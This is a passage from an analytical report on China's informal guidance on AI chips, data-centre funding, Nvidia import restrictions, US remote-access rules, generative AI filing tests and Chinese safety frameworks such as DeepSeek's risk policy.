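The second condition is that new data centre projects that have received any state funds may use only Chinese AI chips, according to two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, The Jakarta Post, 2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. They would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

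In August 2025 officials told data centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese companies, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. By early November the requirement had risen to 100% for state-funded projects.

The 30% line makes sense as a way to limit the cost of compliance. Early in a project, the developer may only have to cancel an order. Later, it has servers, cooling and software designed around particular chips, and removing them would waste the state's money as well as its own. Reviewing these later-stage projects individually also gives officials more influence, because a developer who doesn't know the outcome has reason to offer concessions, such as using Chinese chips for part of the data centre. Reuters' sources did not explain how officials measured completion, which could mean money spent, buildings finished or chips installed.

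Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the phrase "any state funds" is broad. A Reuters review of government tenders found that AI data centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. But the sources did not identify the agency behind the guidance, and said it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces.

They also did not describe a penalty. Officials could withhold money they haven't yet paid, but for money already spent they would need another way to apply pressure, such as withholding a later permit. Local governments may be reluctant to do so. A city that has helped pay for a data centre loses along with the developer if the project stops, and uncertainty over where the guidance applies would give it an excuse to wait.

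A rich company can avoid the condition by building without state money, and a company that has to remove Nvidia chips from one project can install them in another that is privately funded. Either would move foreign chips around without reducing their number, much as limits on Japan's city banks could move loans to other lenders. Officials made this harder by separately telling private companies not to buy certain Nvidia chips.

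Some evidence suggests that the guidance was binding in practice. One source said that a private technology company had put a data centre in a northwestern province on hold before breaking ground. The company had received state funding and planned to use Nvidia chips. If it had had no preference between chips, it would probably have switched and gone ahead. The sources said that other projects had also stopped, but described only this one.

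Compliance clearly has drawbacks. Developers who are used to Nvidia's software have been reluctant to switch to Chinese chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around a large AI conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese labs still want more high-end chips and spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones.

Market shares are weak evidence of the guidance's effect. Nvidia says its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero, but it had already reached zero when Reuters reported on the guidance in November 2025, only weeks after officials issued it. US export controls and earlier Chinese instructions must explain most of the fall. Chinese companies also didn't necessarily have the whole market once Nvidia's share was zero, because AMD and Intel sell data centre chips in China too, and Nvidia's more powerful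 chips were widely available there through unofficial channels.

The effect of the guidance is clearer from individual chips than from the totals. US rules allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, so if a state-funded data centre cancelled an H20 order, the cause was Chinese guidance. US rules barred exports of the faster B200 and H200, but buyers in China could still get them. Through the guidance, Chinese authorities could tell these data centres to remove those chips, whereas the US government could not inspect the data centres.

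### Power, land and the state as a customer

A data centre also needs land, a grid connection and a lot of electricity. Officials could attach a condition about chips to any of these, even for projects that take no state money. Like the approval of a chip plant, land and grid approval would give officials strong leverage, mainly before construction. They would have less leverage once a data centre is running, because cutting off its power would be a drastic step.

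Cheap electricity gives officials influence for longer, because the data centre pays for power every month. Suppose that Chinese chips need 40% more electricity than foreign ones for the same work (an invented figure). With a discount *d*, the two electricity bills are equal when

1.4 × (1 − *d*) = 1,

which gives a discount of about 29%. A larger discount would also help to pay for adapting software. A company can calculate exactly what it loses by refusing, so a discount would attract companies for which switching is cheap and have little effect on those for which it is expensive.

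Energy-efficiency limits are a less precise tool. A common measure divides a data centre's total electricity use by what its computing equipment uses, so it mostly captures cooling and other overheads. A building full of Nvidia chips can score as well as one full of Chinese chips. A limit on electricity per calculation would distinguish between chips, but in the example above it would penalise the Chinese ones.

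Published guidance on data centres is vaguer than the unpublished conditions. Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) describes 17 tasks that the industry ministry set out in June 2026. One target is more than 75% coverage by 2028 for city networks that connect users to computing power within a millisecond. The ministry also wants faster links between the national computing hubs and major advances in key technologies by 2030. These are goals for the whole country, so an individual company can hardly violate them. They are probably most useful to a developer as a hint about which locations and projects officials will favour.

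The state can avoid the compliance problem by buying the chips itself. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, according to Nyheter24's *Kina förbereder AI-plan* (2026). This 80% minimum is looser than the ban on foreign chips in state-funded projects. It may cover more than chips, or the planners may doubt that Chinese companies can supply enough of them.

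Chip supply is a serious constraint. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, notes that limited Chinese chip production could hold back the plan. US sanctions on equipment have restricted SMIC's output of advanced chips, and officials have to waive the 50% rule for the production lines that make them. If Chinese plants can't make enough AI chips, a data centre restricted to Chinese chips has to wait, pay more or open with less compute.

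## Instructions to Chinese companies about buying Nvidia chips

Companies that build data centres without state money also receive instructions about chips. From the summer of 2025, officials told Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and others to stop or limit purchases from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips. This is one of the most direct tests of informal guidance, because the companies clearly wanted the chips. Chinese alternatives were scarce and worse at training large models.

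The instructions concerned four Nvidia products:

| Chip | Type | Washington's position | Beijing's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Data-centre chip, slowed down to meet US limits | Blocked April 2025, allowed again from July | Discouraged, summer 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Workstation chip designed to meet US limits | Allowed | Tests and orders stopped, September 2025 |
| H200 | Full-strength data-centre chip, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line | Barred until December 2025, then licensed case by case | Orders frozen in January 2026, small purchases from July |
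| RTX Pro 5500 | Workstation chip about as fast as the 6000D | Allowed | Ministry asked for purchase plans, September 2026 |

### Two chips built to pass US rules

Nvidia designed the H20 to be just weak enough to comply with US export rules. The US government still blocked its sale to China in April 2025, in a letter to the company, then said in July that sales could resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track or disable the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, and asking some of them why they could not use Chinese chips.

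Accounts of what officials wrote in those notices come from unnamed people, but Nvidia has reported its sales publicly. In late August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if the politics allowed. It sold about $50 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors. The US government had also demanded 15% of the revenue but had not yet written rules for collecting it, which may have held up some sales. Still, such a large shortfall would be hard to explain if Chinese buyers had felt free to order.

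The Cyberspace Administration was blunter in September, when it told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Companies did not need its permit to buy the chips, but it had fined Didi, and it supervises the apps that earn Alibaba and ByteDance their money.

The companies may have given up little. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean article based on later Reuters reporting, says that Chinese companies had been reluctant to buy the 6000D because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Bloomberg's report that several companies had planned to buy it could also be right if their orders were modest and the rest stayed away. If they did give up little, the cost of compliance *C* in the model from the first section was low, and the episode is weaker evidence of the force of guidance than headlines suggested at the time.

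In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs officers had since begun strict inspections at major ports to make sure companies had stopped ordering the two chips.

### The H200: from a freeze to a trickle

Chinese companies had more to gain from the H200. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the press soon reported Chinese demand of more than two million chips for 2026.

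In the first week of January, officials asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, relayed in Sriram (2026), *China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips*. The Information's unnamed sources said Beijing wanted to prevent stockpiling while it decided whether to admit the chips and on what terms. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes one idea, a quota that would require H200 buyers to also buy a set proportion of Chinese chips.

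Within a week, officials had replaced the freeze with vaguer guidance. They said they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research labs, and told companies to buy only when "necessary", without defining the word. Some Chinese server makers had reportedly already placed nonrefundable orders. Nvidia disputes this and says it doesn't take payment for undelivered orders. Neither account identifies the agency that spoke to the companies.

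The instruction had some enforcement behind it. Reuters reported in mid-January, again citing unnamed people, that the customs authorities had told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country.

This block lasted for months. In May, Kress said that the H200 had yet to bring in any revenue from China and that Nvidia was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed", according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal".

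By then officials had started to relent. On 8 July The Information reported that they had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, a leading AI start-up, that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to state how many it needed and why. The South China Morning Post confirmed the plan with its own source, and its article *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that each company also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The total for all companies might stay below 200,000 chips, half the number a single data centre can use.

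Deliveries began in August. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and told them they could ship chips to Hong Kong. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the approvals as individual import licences.

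In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each by then, according to the Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| H200 chips | Number | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Chinese demand for 2026 | More than 2 million | January 2026 |
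| Orders that Alibaba and ByteDance were ready to place | More than 200,000 each | January 2026 |
| Possible total that Beijing would allow | Under 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Washington's limit for ByteDance and for Tencent | Up to 100,000 each | August 2026 |
| Chips that reached large mainland companies | About 10,000 each | August and November 2026 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |

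Every figure in the table comes from people whom reporters did not name.

A company that received 10,000 H200s instead of the 100,000 the US allows it to buy could train a model with only a tenth of the compute in the same time. This comparison leaves out the other chips the companies own.

Most recently, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation, Hopper, to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

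### The instruction and the customs block

Officials instructed companies on H200 orders and separately decided at the border which chips to let in. Companies can quietly ignore the instructions, but they can't use chips that customs won't release.

Of the two, the border control has much stronger evidence behind it. Companies still wanted the chips after January, and the chips that did arrive came in the small lots that officials approved. Kress's remark in May also points to the border, since Nvidia's uncertainty was about imports. The stock in Hong Kong makes sense only if somebody expected to use or sell the chips and then could not get them across the border.

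The stock in Hong Kong is not a sign of defiance, though, because regulators had told companies in August that they could send chips there. The spoken instruction may also have reduced orders, but nobody can know how many H200s Alibaba would have ordered if officials had never called.

Customs holds also make the instruction harder to ignore. Suppose a company bought 100,000 H200s anyway, at an illustrative price of $25,000 each, and customs held them. It would have $2.5 billion tied up in chips it could not use. If the chips lost a fifth of their purchase price each year, the delay would cost $500 million a year, plus storage and interest. Officials would not need to find the company, open a case or impose a fine. Once executives expect customs to hold the chips, the phone call serves mostly as advance warning that the order would waste money.

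China's Foreign Trade Law lets the state restrict imports to protect national security or help establish a domestic industry, but it requires the authorities to publish a list of the restricted goods. If a company were willing to sue, the authorities would find it hard to defend withholding approval for an unlisted product.

US conditions, which add delay and expense, are a rival explanation for the slow start. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 January, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that officials would review each license application separately. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely. The Chinese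 importer must also vet its own customers, which is awkward for a cloud company that rents computing power to thousands of them. Chips also had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff. But Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, and its conditions don't explain why chips that had already left for Hong Kong stopped there.

There is some reason to doubt the figure of 600,000. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips that arrived there lawfully before mid-July should have counted in Kessler's "minimal" exports, and most of the stock must then have arrived later. But Nvidia's sales to China for the quarter to late October were $2.4 billion, which would buy only about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, or about 210,000 at $11,400, the price of the far weaker RTX Pro 5500. Either most of the stock belongs to sellers who have not yet found a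 buyer, or it arrived through channels that Nvidia does not count as sales to China, or the two people who gave the number were wrong. A smaller stockpile would still be evidence that chips were stuck at the border, but not that Beijing was holding back several times as many as it had ever planned to admit.

### Middlemen and weaker chips

Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many. One person cited by AsiaOne said that by the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (close to $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The same person said that servers with Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China altogether, cost more than 20 million yuan.

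An H200 costs about 750,000 yuan on the unofficial market, up from about 250,000, so a middleman can spend far more on getting each chip across the border and still make a profit. Tighter controls therefore increase the incentive to evade them, as they did when banks relabelled loans. But if chips were crossing in large numbers, the price would have fallen towards the Hong Kong price, so the tripled price suggests that few are getting through.

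Part of the increase comes from demand for AI computing, which rose sharply everywhere in 2026, rather than from customs. Kwon reports that the 6000D, which Nvidia has discontinued, has doubled in price in China. The H200 figure is also one person's report of asking prices, and actual sale prices can be lower.

The RTX Pro 5500 looks at first like a much larger way around the guidance. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of these cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, and total Chinese orders exceed six million, according to two people cited in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). At least one order is public, from Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology, which disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 cards and warned investors that shortages or foreign rules could delay or reduce the delivery.

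These orders were probably not evasion, since companies that report their planned purchases to the government are not hiding them. In September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many of the cards they planned to buy. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) presents the request as a sign that Beijing might allow the purchases.

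The request almost exactly reversed the instruction of a year earlier, since the 5500 performs about as well as the 6000D. Orders rose from tens of thousands in 2025 to millions after officials relented, but this increase overstates the strength of the earlier guidance. Chinese companies were also much shorter of compute by the autumn of 2026, and a card that had seemed overpriced a year before now seemed worth buying.

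Order numbers also exaggerate demand when buyers expect rationing. If Nvidia will fill a tenth of each order, a company that needs 100,000 cards has reason to ask for a million. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested. The estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* is lower still. Another Reuters source said Nvidia could make no more than three million cards for the whole world in 2027. If any of these figures is right, Nvidia's production now limits how many cards reach China, and Beijing gives up little by permitting purchases.

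### Renting chips abroad

The instructions about buying and importing chips did not stop companies from renting them in other countries. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in places such as Thailand and Malaysia (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). An engineer in Beijing can train a model on a server in Johor and download it over the internet, without anything passing through customs.

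Chinese officials seem not to have minded AI companies using foreign chips abroad. They told ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, which was close to telling them to compute offshore. A government that mainly wants to keep its home market for Chinese chipmakers loses little from this. Washington treated the H200s in Hong Kong as exported to China, while Beijing did not yet treat them as imported. The chips were also of little use there if the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* is right that the city "can't power them".

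The option to rent chips overseas probably made the import block easier for Chinese companies to tolerate. It lowered *C* in the model, because a company that went without H200s at home could still train on better chips abroad. The big internet companies may have complied partly for that reason, so their compliance doesn't show what they would have done without that option.

Washington has now also restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. In May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chip transactions involving Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, covers foreign data centres that Chinese companies don't own. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that remotely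 provides a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres and chip exporters must check who their customers are and who owns them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely places for diversion. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an exception for companies with American parents if the exporter reports the transaction. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a firm in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang's *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (2026), and this suspicion added to the pressure for the rule.

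It is still uncertain how much this formal, published regulation will reduce rental. It applies to exports and transfers of chips, so data centres that already own theirs may be able to keep renting them out for a while. Much depends on how officials interpret "significant". A Chinese company could also split its work among several providers so that each share is too small to notice. But the rule puts the duty on the company that owns the chips and needs more of them, and a Malaysian data centre would lose more by being cut off from Nvidia's next generation than by turning away one Chinese customer.

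The rule makes Beijing's guidance harder to maintain. Every training run that moves back from Malaysia needs chips on the mainland, so companies will press harder for the H200s that officials have been refusing. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS issued the rule.

### Why the instructions kept changing

Between August 2025 and November 2026, officials discouraged purchases of one Nvidia chip, stopped purchases of a second, and froze a third before allowing it in small batches. They then invited orders for a fourth chip that closely resembled the second. The instructions were loosely worded throughout. For example, "necessary" could cover almost any purchase by an AI company or almost none.

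The Decoder suggests that officials left "necessary" vague on purpose, so that they could loosen the limit later without announcing a change. This seems right, but vague wording does not always work. The market regulator's call for "rational" competition, also undefined, did little to stop the food delivery price war. Officials could leave "necessary" undefined for the H200 because they also decided on every shipment at the border, so companies had to go to them to find out what the word meant.

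Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in January that the company would treat purchase orders as the signal of Beijing's approval and did not expect a formal announcement. This uncertainty left suppliers guessing at Chinese policy from their customers' behaviour while the customers waited for officials. Anyone who sent chips to Hong Kong was betting that the policy would change again. When a government often reverses itself, companies prepare for the next reversal, which weakens the instruction in force.

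Observers explain the policy as protection for Chinese chipmakers, as bargaining with Washington, and as a response to security risks.

Protecting Chinese chipmakers is the motive that best fits the H200 terms. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running models that are already trained) and to buy H200s for training, where domestic chips are weakest. They also asked companies why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts whom Feng quotes call the July easing a "middle-ground solution" that gives Chinese chipmakers more time. Protection fits the RTX Pro 5500 less well, because Kwon reports that companies want it mainly for inference, the work that officials had reserved for domestic chips. The most likely explanation is that Chinese plants could not make enough chips, so further protection would have left AI companies short without increasing sales of domestic chips.

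The timing gives some support to the bargaining account. Beijing turned against the H20 within weeks after Washington allowed it, and limited the H200 in the same week that the US published its new licensing policy. If officials wanted better chips, refusing these was a way to signal that, and it also denied Washington its share of the sales. But a simpler motive would produce the same timing, because Chinese officials had no reason to restrict a chip until Washington let Nvidia sell it. No obvious US concession explains the July easing, which reports attribute to the shortage of computing power.

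Security concerns explain which buyers were excluded. Even when officials were expected to approve commercial H200 purchases in January, they planned to exclude the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. They also objected to the H20 over concerns about backdoors. Security concerns explain the limits on quantity less well, because a backdoor would be as dangerous in the first 10,000 chips as in the next 90,000. Officials could reply that buying fewer chips limits the damage if they fail, but that argument is more about dependence than spying.

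Several agencies were involved, and they may have had different aims. The Cyberspace Administration, whose job includes data security, gave the harshest instruction, in September 2025. The industry ministry, which is responsible for both chipmakers and the companies that need chips, collected the purchase plans a year later. Some of the reversals may reflect which agency had more influence at the time. Chinese officials have not publicly explained the reversals. Asked about the July reports, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that the country's position on US chip exports had been consistent.

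## Guidance documents, standards and filing for large models

A developer with enough chips to train a large model still can't offer it to the Chinese public until the Cyberspace Administration accepts a filing for it. The criteria for accepting a filing come from a document that isn't legally binding, but officials have made it binding in practice by using it as the checklist for this mandatory procedure.

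The filing procedure rests on a formal departmental rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that Article 17 applies to services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people, which probably includes almost any public chatbot. Providers of these services must register with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and be reasonably transparent and reliable. Engineers can't test for any of this without knowing which answers count as failures and how many failures officials will accept.

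In February 2024, TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It is a technical document, which ranks below even a recommended standard, but it directs companies that are filing to assess their services by its method and submit the report. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes it as setting a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17.

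Chinese law doesn't let ministries create permits by departmental rule, which may be why the Interim Measures use the term "filing", a word for notifying the authorities. The difference between a filing and a permit matters little to developers, who need the regulator's acceptance before launch either way. In the model from the first section, the lever *L* is everything the company would earn from the Chinese public. The chance of detection *p* is close to one for a well-known chatbot, because the regulator can't miss a service that millions of people use.

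### What the tests measure

TC260 lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion or harming the image of the state, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A sample passes if it contains none of these risks.

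| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% pass |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% pass, in separate checks by people, keywords and a classifier |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

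A model that refused every question about politics would fail the last test, because the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Out of 300 questions of each type, the model has to refuse at least 285 of those it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. A crude keyword filter would struggle with that, so the developer has to train the model to tell the two apart. This requirement probably changed Chinese models more than anything else on the checklist, although big internet companies already censored user content and would have tried to keep their chatbots out of political trouble anyway.

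The procedure's main weakness is that the company writes the questions, runs the tests and marks the answers, unless it chooses to hire an outside assessor. If a model would pass on 89% of the 2,000 questions in the bank, a random draw of 1,000 would have about a 9% chance of reaching the 90% mark, and a company that made five draws would have more than a one-in-three chance of reaching it at least once. The company could also raise its score by writing easier questions, which would be simpler than repeating the draw.

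TC260 limits this temptation by making individuals answerable. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legality must all sign the report. The company can also report that it only partly meets the requirements, if it explains each failure. Officials then decide how much noncompliance to accept, so they still have plenty of discretion even though the checklist sets exact percentages.

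### From test results to a filing number

A hypothetical start-up in Beijing that has built its own chatbot would go through these steps:

1. It builds the question banks and a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which it should update every week.
2. It runs the tests, retrains the model where it fails, and has the managers sign the report.
3. It submits the report through the city's internet office, the local arm of the Cyberspace Administration.
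4. The national regulator completes the filing and adds the service to its public list.
5. The start-up displays the model's name and filing number where users can easily see them.
6. It assesses the model again after every important update.

Step 3 leaves room for informal guidance. According to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials now advise companies one-to-one, and filing takes two months on average. Nobody publishes this advice. A company waiting for its filing number has a strong incentive to follow it, even where it goes beyond the checklist.

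Large foreign companies also go through the filing process. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing that extended Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to iPads and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model has an easier route. It registers the app with the local internet office and doesn't need a national filing. The numbers of both have grown quickly, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026):

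| Total by | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures show how many companies complied, but don't cover those that didn't. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its July 2026 digest that the first phase of a campaign by the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. The digest does not break that number down, and many of the products may have been tiny apps that broke other rules. Even so, the total is more than six times the number of services and apps on the two lists. Filing probably binds large developers tightly, but it probably binds small ones only when a campaign reaches them.

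### The standard that replaced the checklist

In November 2025 a recommended national standard replaced the technical document. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark. According to its introduction, it supports filing and registration. It moves the size of the question banks and the refusal rates into an appendix marked "for reference". Its new requirements include checking models regularly for backdoors and building safeguards into models that run on phones and other devices.

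Three clauses are missing from the new standard's main text:

- Providers no longer have to assess the security of their supply of chips, software and computing power. This was the one part of the checklist that dealt directly with compute.
- They no longer have to choose a filed model when they build on another company's model. The registration procedure may make that clause less necessary, since it covers apps that call filed models.
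- They no longer have to watch for long-term risks. The 2024 document told them to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons.

The new text is therefore closer to pure content control than the old one. The reasons for the change are not public, but Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading model developer, all helped to draft the standard, and companies are unlikely to volunteer for tests they expect to fail. Their involvement also lowers the cost of compliance, *C*, because the standard probably resembles what they already do. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts in its introductory note that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update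 their models so fast.

### What a developer can do without filing

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model of any size and use it internally, for instance to write code or run experiments, without filing anything.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, also seems to fall outside the filing procedure. TC260 defines a provider as anyone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, and a downloadable file is neither kind of interface. Anyone who uses the weights to launch a public chatbot in China must file, but a user who runs the model at home or abroad does not have to.

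Even for services that do file, the tests mostly cover what a model says. None of the 31 risks is a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software. A model that declines political questions could therefore pass with a perfect score even if it can break into a power grid.

The checklist also has no question about the size of the training run. A developer that used 10^24 FLOP and one that used 10^26, a hundred times as much, could submit identical reports. The Interim Measures let officials ask a provider about the source and scale of its training data, but give them no similar power to ask about compute.

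### Frameworks and pledges without a procedure

Chinese agencies and companies have addressed the dangers that filing leaves out, but in documents that no official uses to approve anything.

TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Version 2.0 adds a principle of preventing loss of control over AI and proposes grading risks by a system's use, scale and level of intelligence. No developer is publicly known to have changed its tests because of the framework. It seems to have influence through other documents, since TC260 drew on it when drafting a plan for future safety standards. Officials could later make one of those standards part of a procedure, as they did with the filing checklist.

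In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments arranged by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A revised version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

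There is little public evidence that the pledges changed anything in the first two years. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. A signatory would be expected to run such tests. But unpublished tests can't be compared with what the company did before it signed, and developers elsewhere were running similar tests without any Chinese pledge.

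In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported its tests of 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. No procedure required the developers to respond to the findings.

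The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the most detailed Chinese framework for extreme risks in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark the point beyond which a developer may have to stop development or release. For biological weapons, it names specific benchmarks for testing dangerous knowledge. The two organisations offered it as a model for others to adopt, so it has authority only if developers choose to use it.

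### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published the summary of a risk policy that looks much like what these documents had recommended. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek tests every model whose weights it plans to publish without the safeguards that protect its own website, because those safeguards don't travel with the weights. It then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk:

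| Tier | Ability compared with other models | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the strongest closed ones | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the strongest closed models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin, and committee approval |

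The committee has at least seven members from management and from teams such as safety, legal, product and operations. It can invite outside experts, but DeepSeek's own staff make the decision.

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek has a model slightly better than any whose weights are public, which puts it in L2. If a competitor then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. This makes some sense, because a model weaker than one anybody can download adds little danger. But it also means the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone who uses the same rule. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the tiers apply to models DeepSeek has developed but not yet released, so the system affects release but does not limit training.

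The policy is a real change in what DeepSeek publishes, but Chinese pledges may not have caused it. The policy's four risks closely match those in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy's title also uses the European term "systemic risk". The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act, and those who don't sign it must show compliance in another way. It works much like TC260's checklist. DeepSeek may have responded to the Code, a voluntary document backed by a European procedure, after two years in which the Chinese documents had produced nothing comparable in public.

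The committee looks more like a product of Chinese rules. DeepSeek calls it a science and technology ethics committee, and under trial measures from 2023, companies doing ethically sensitive AI research were already supposed to set up such committees with at least seven members. The resemblances don't establish which source mattered more, or whether DeepSeek would have written a policy anyway as its models became more dangerous.

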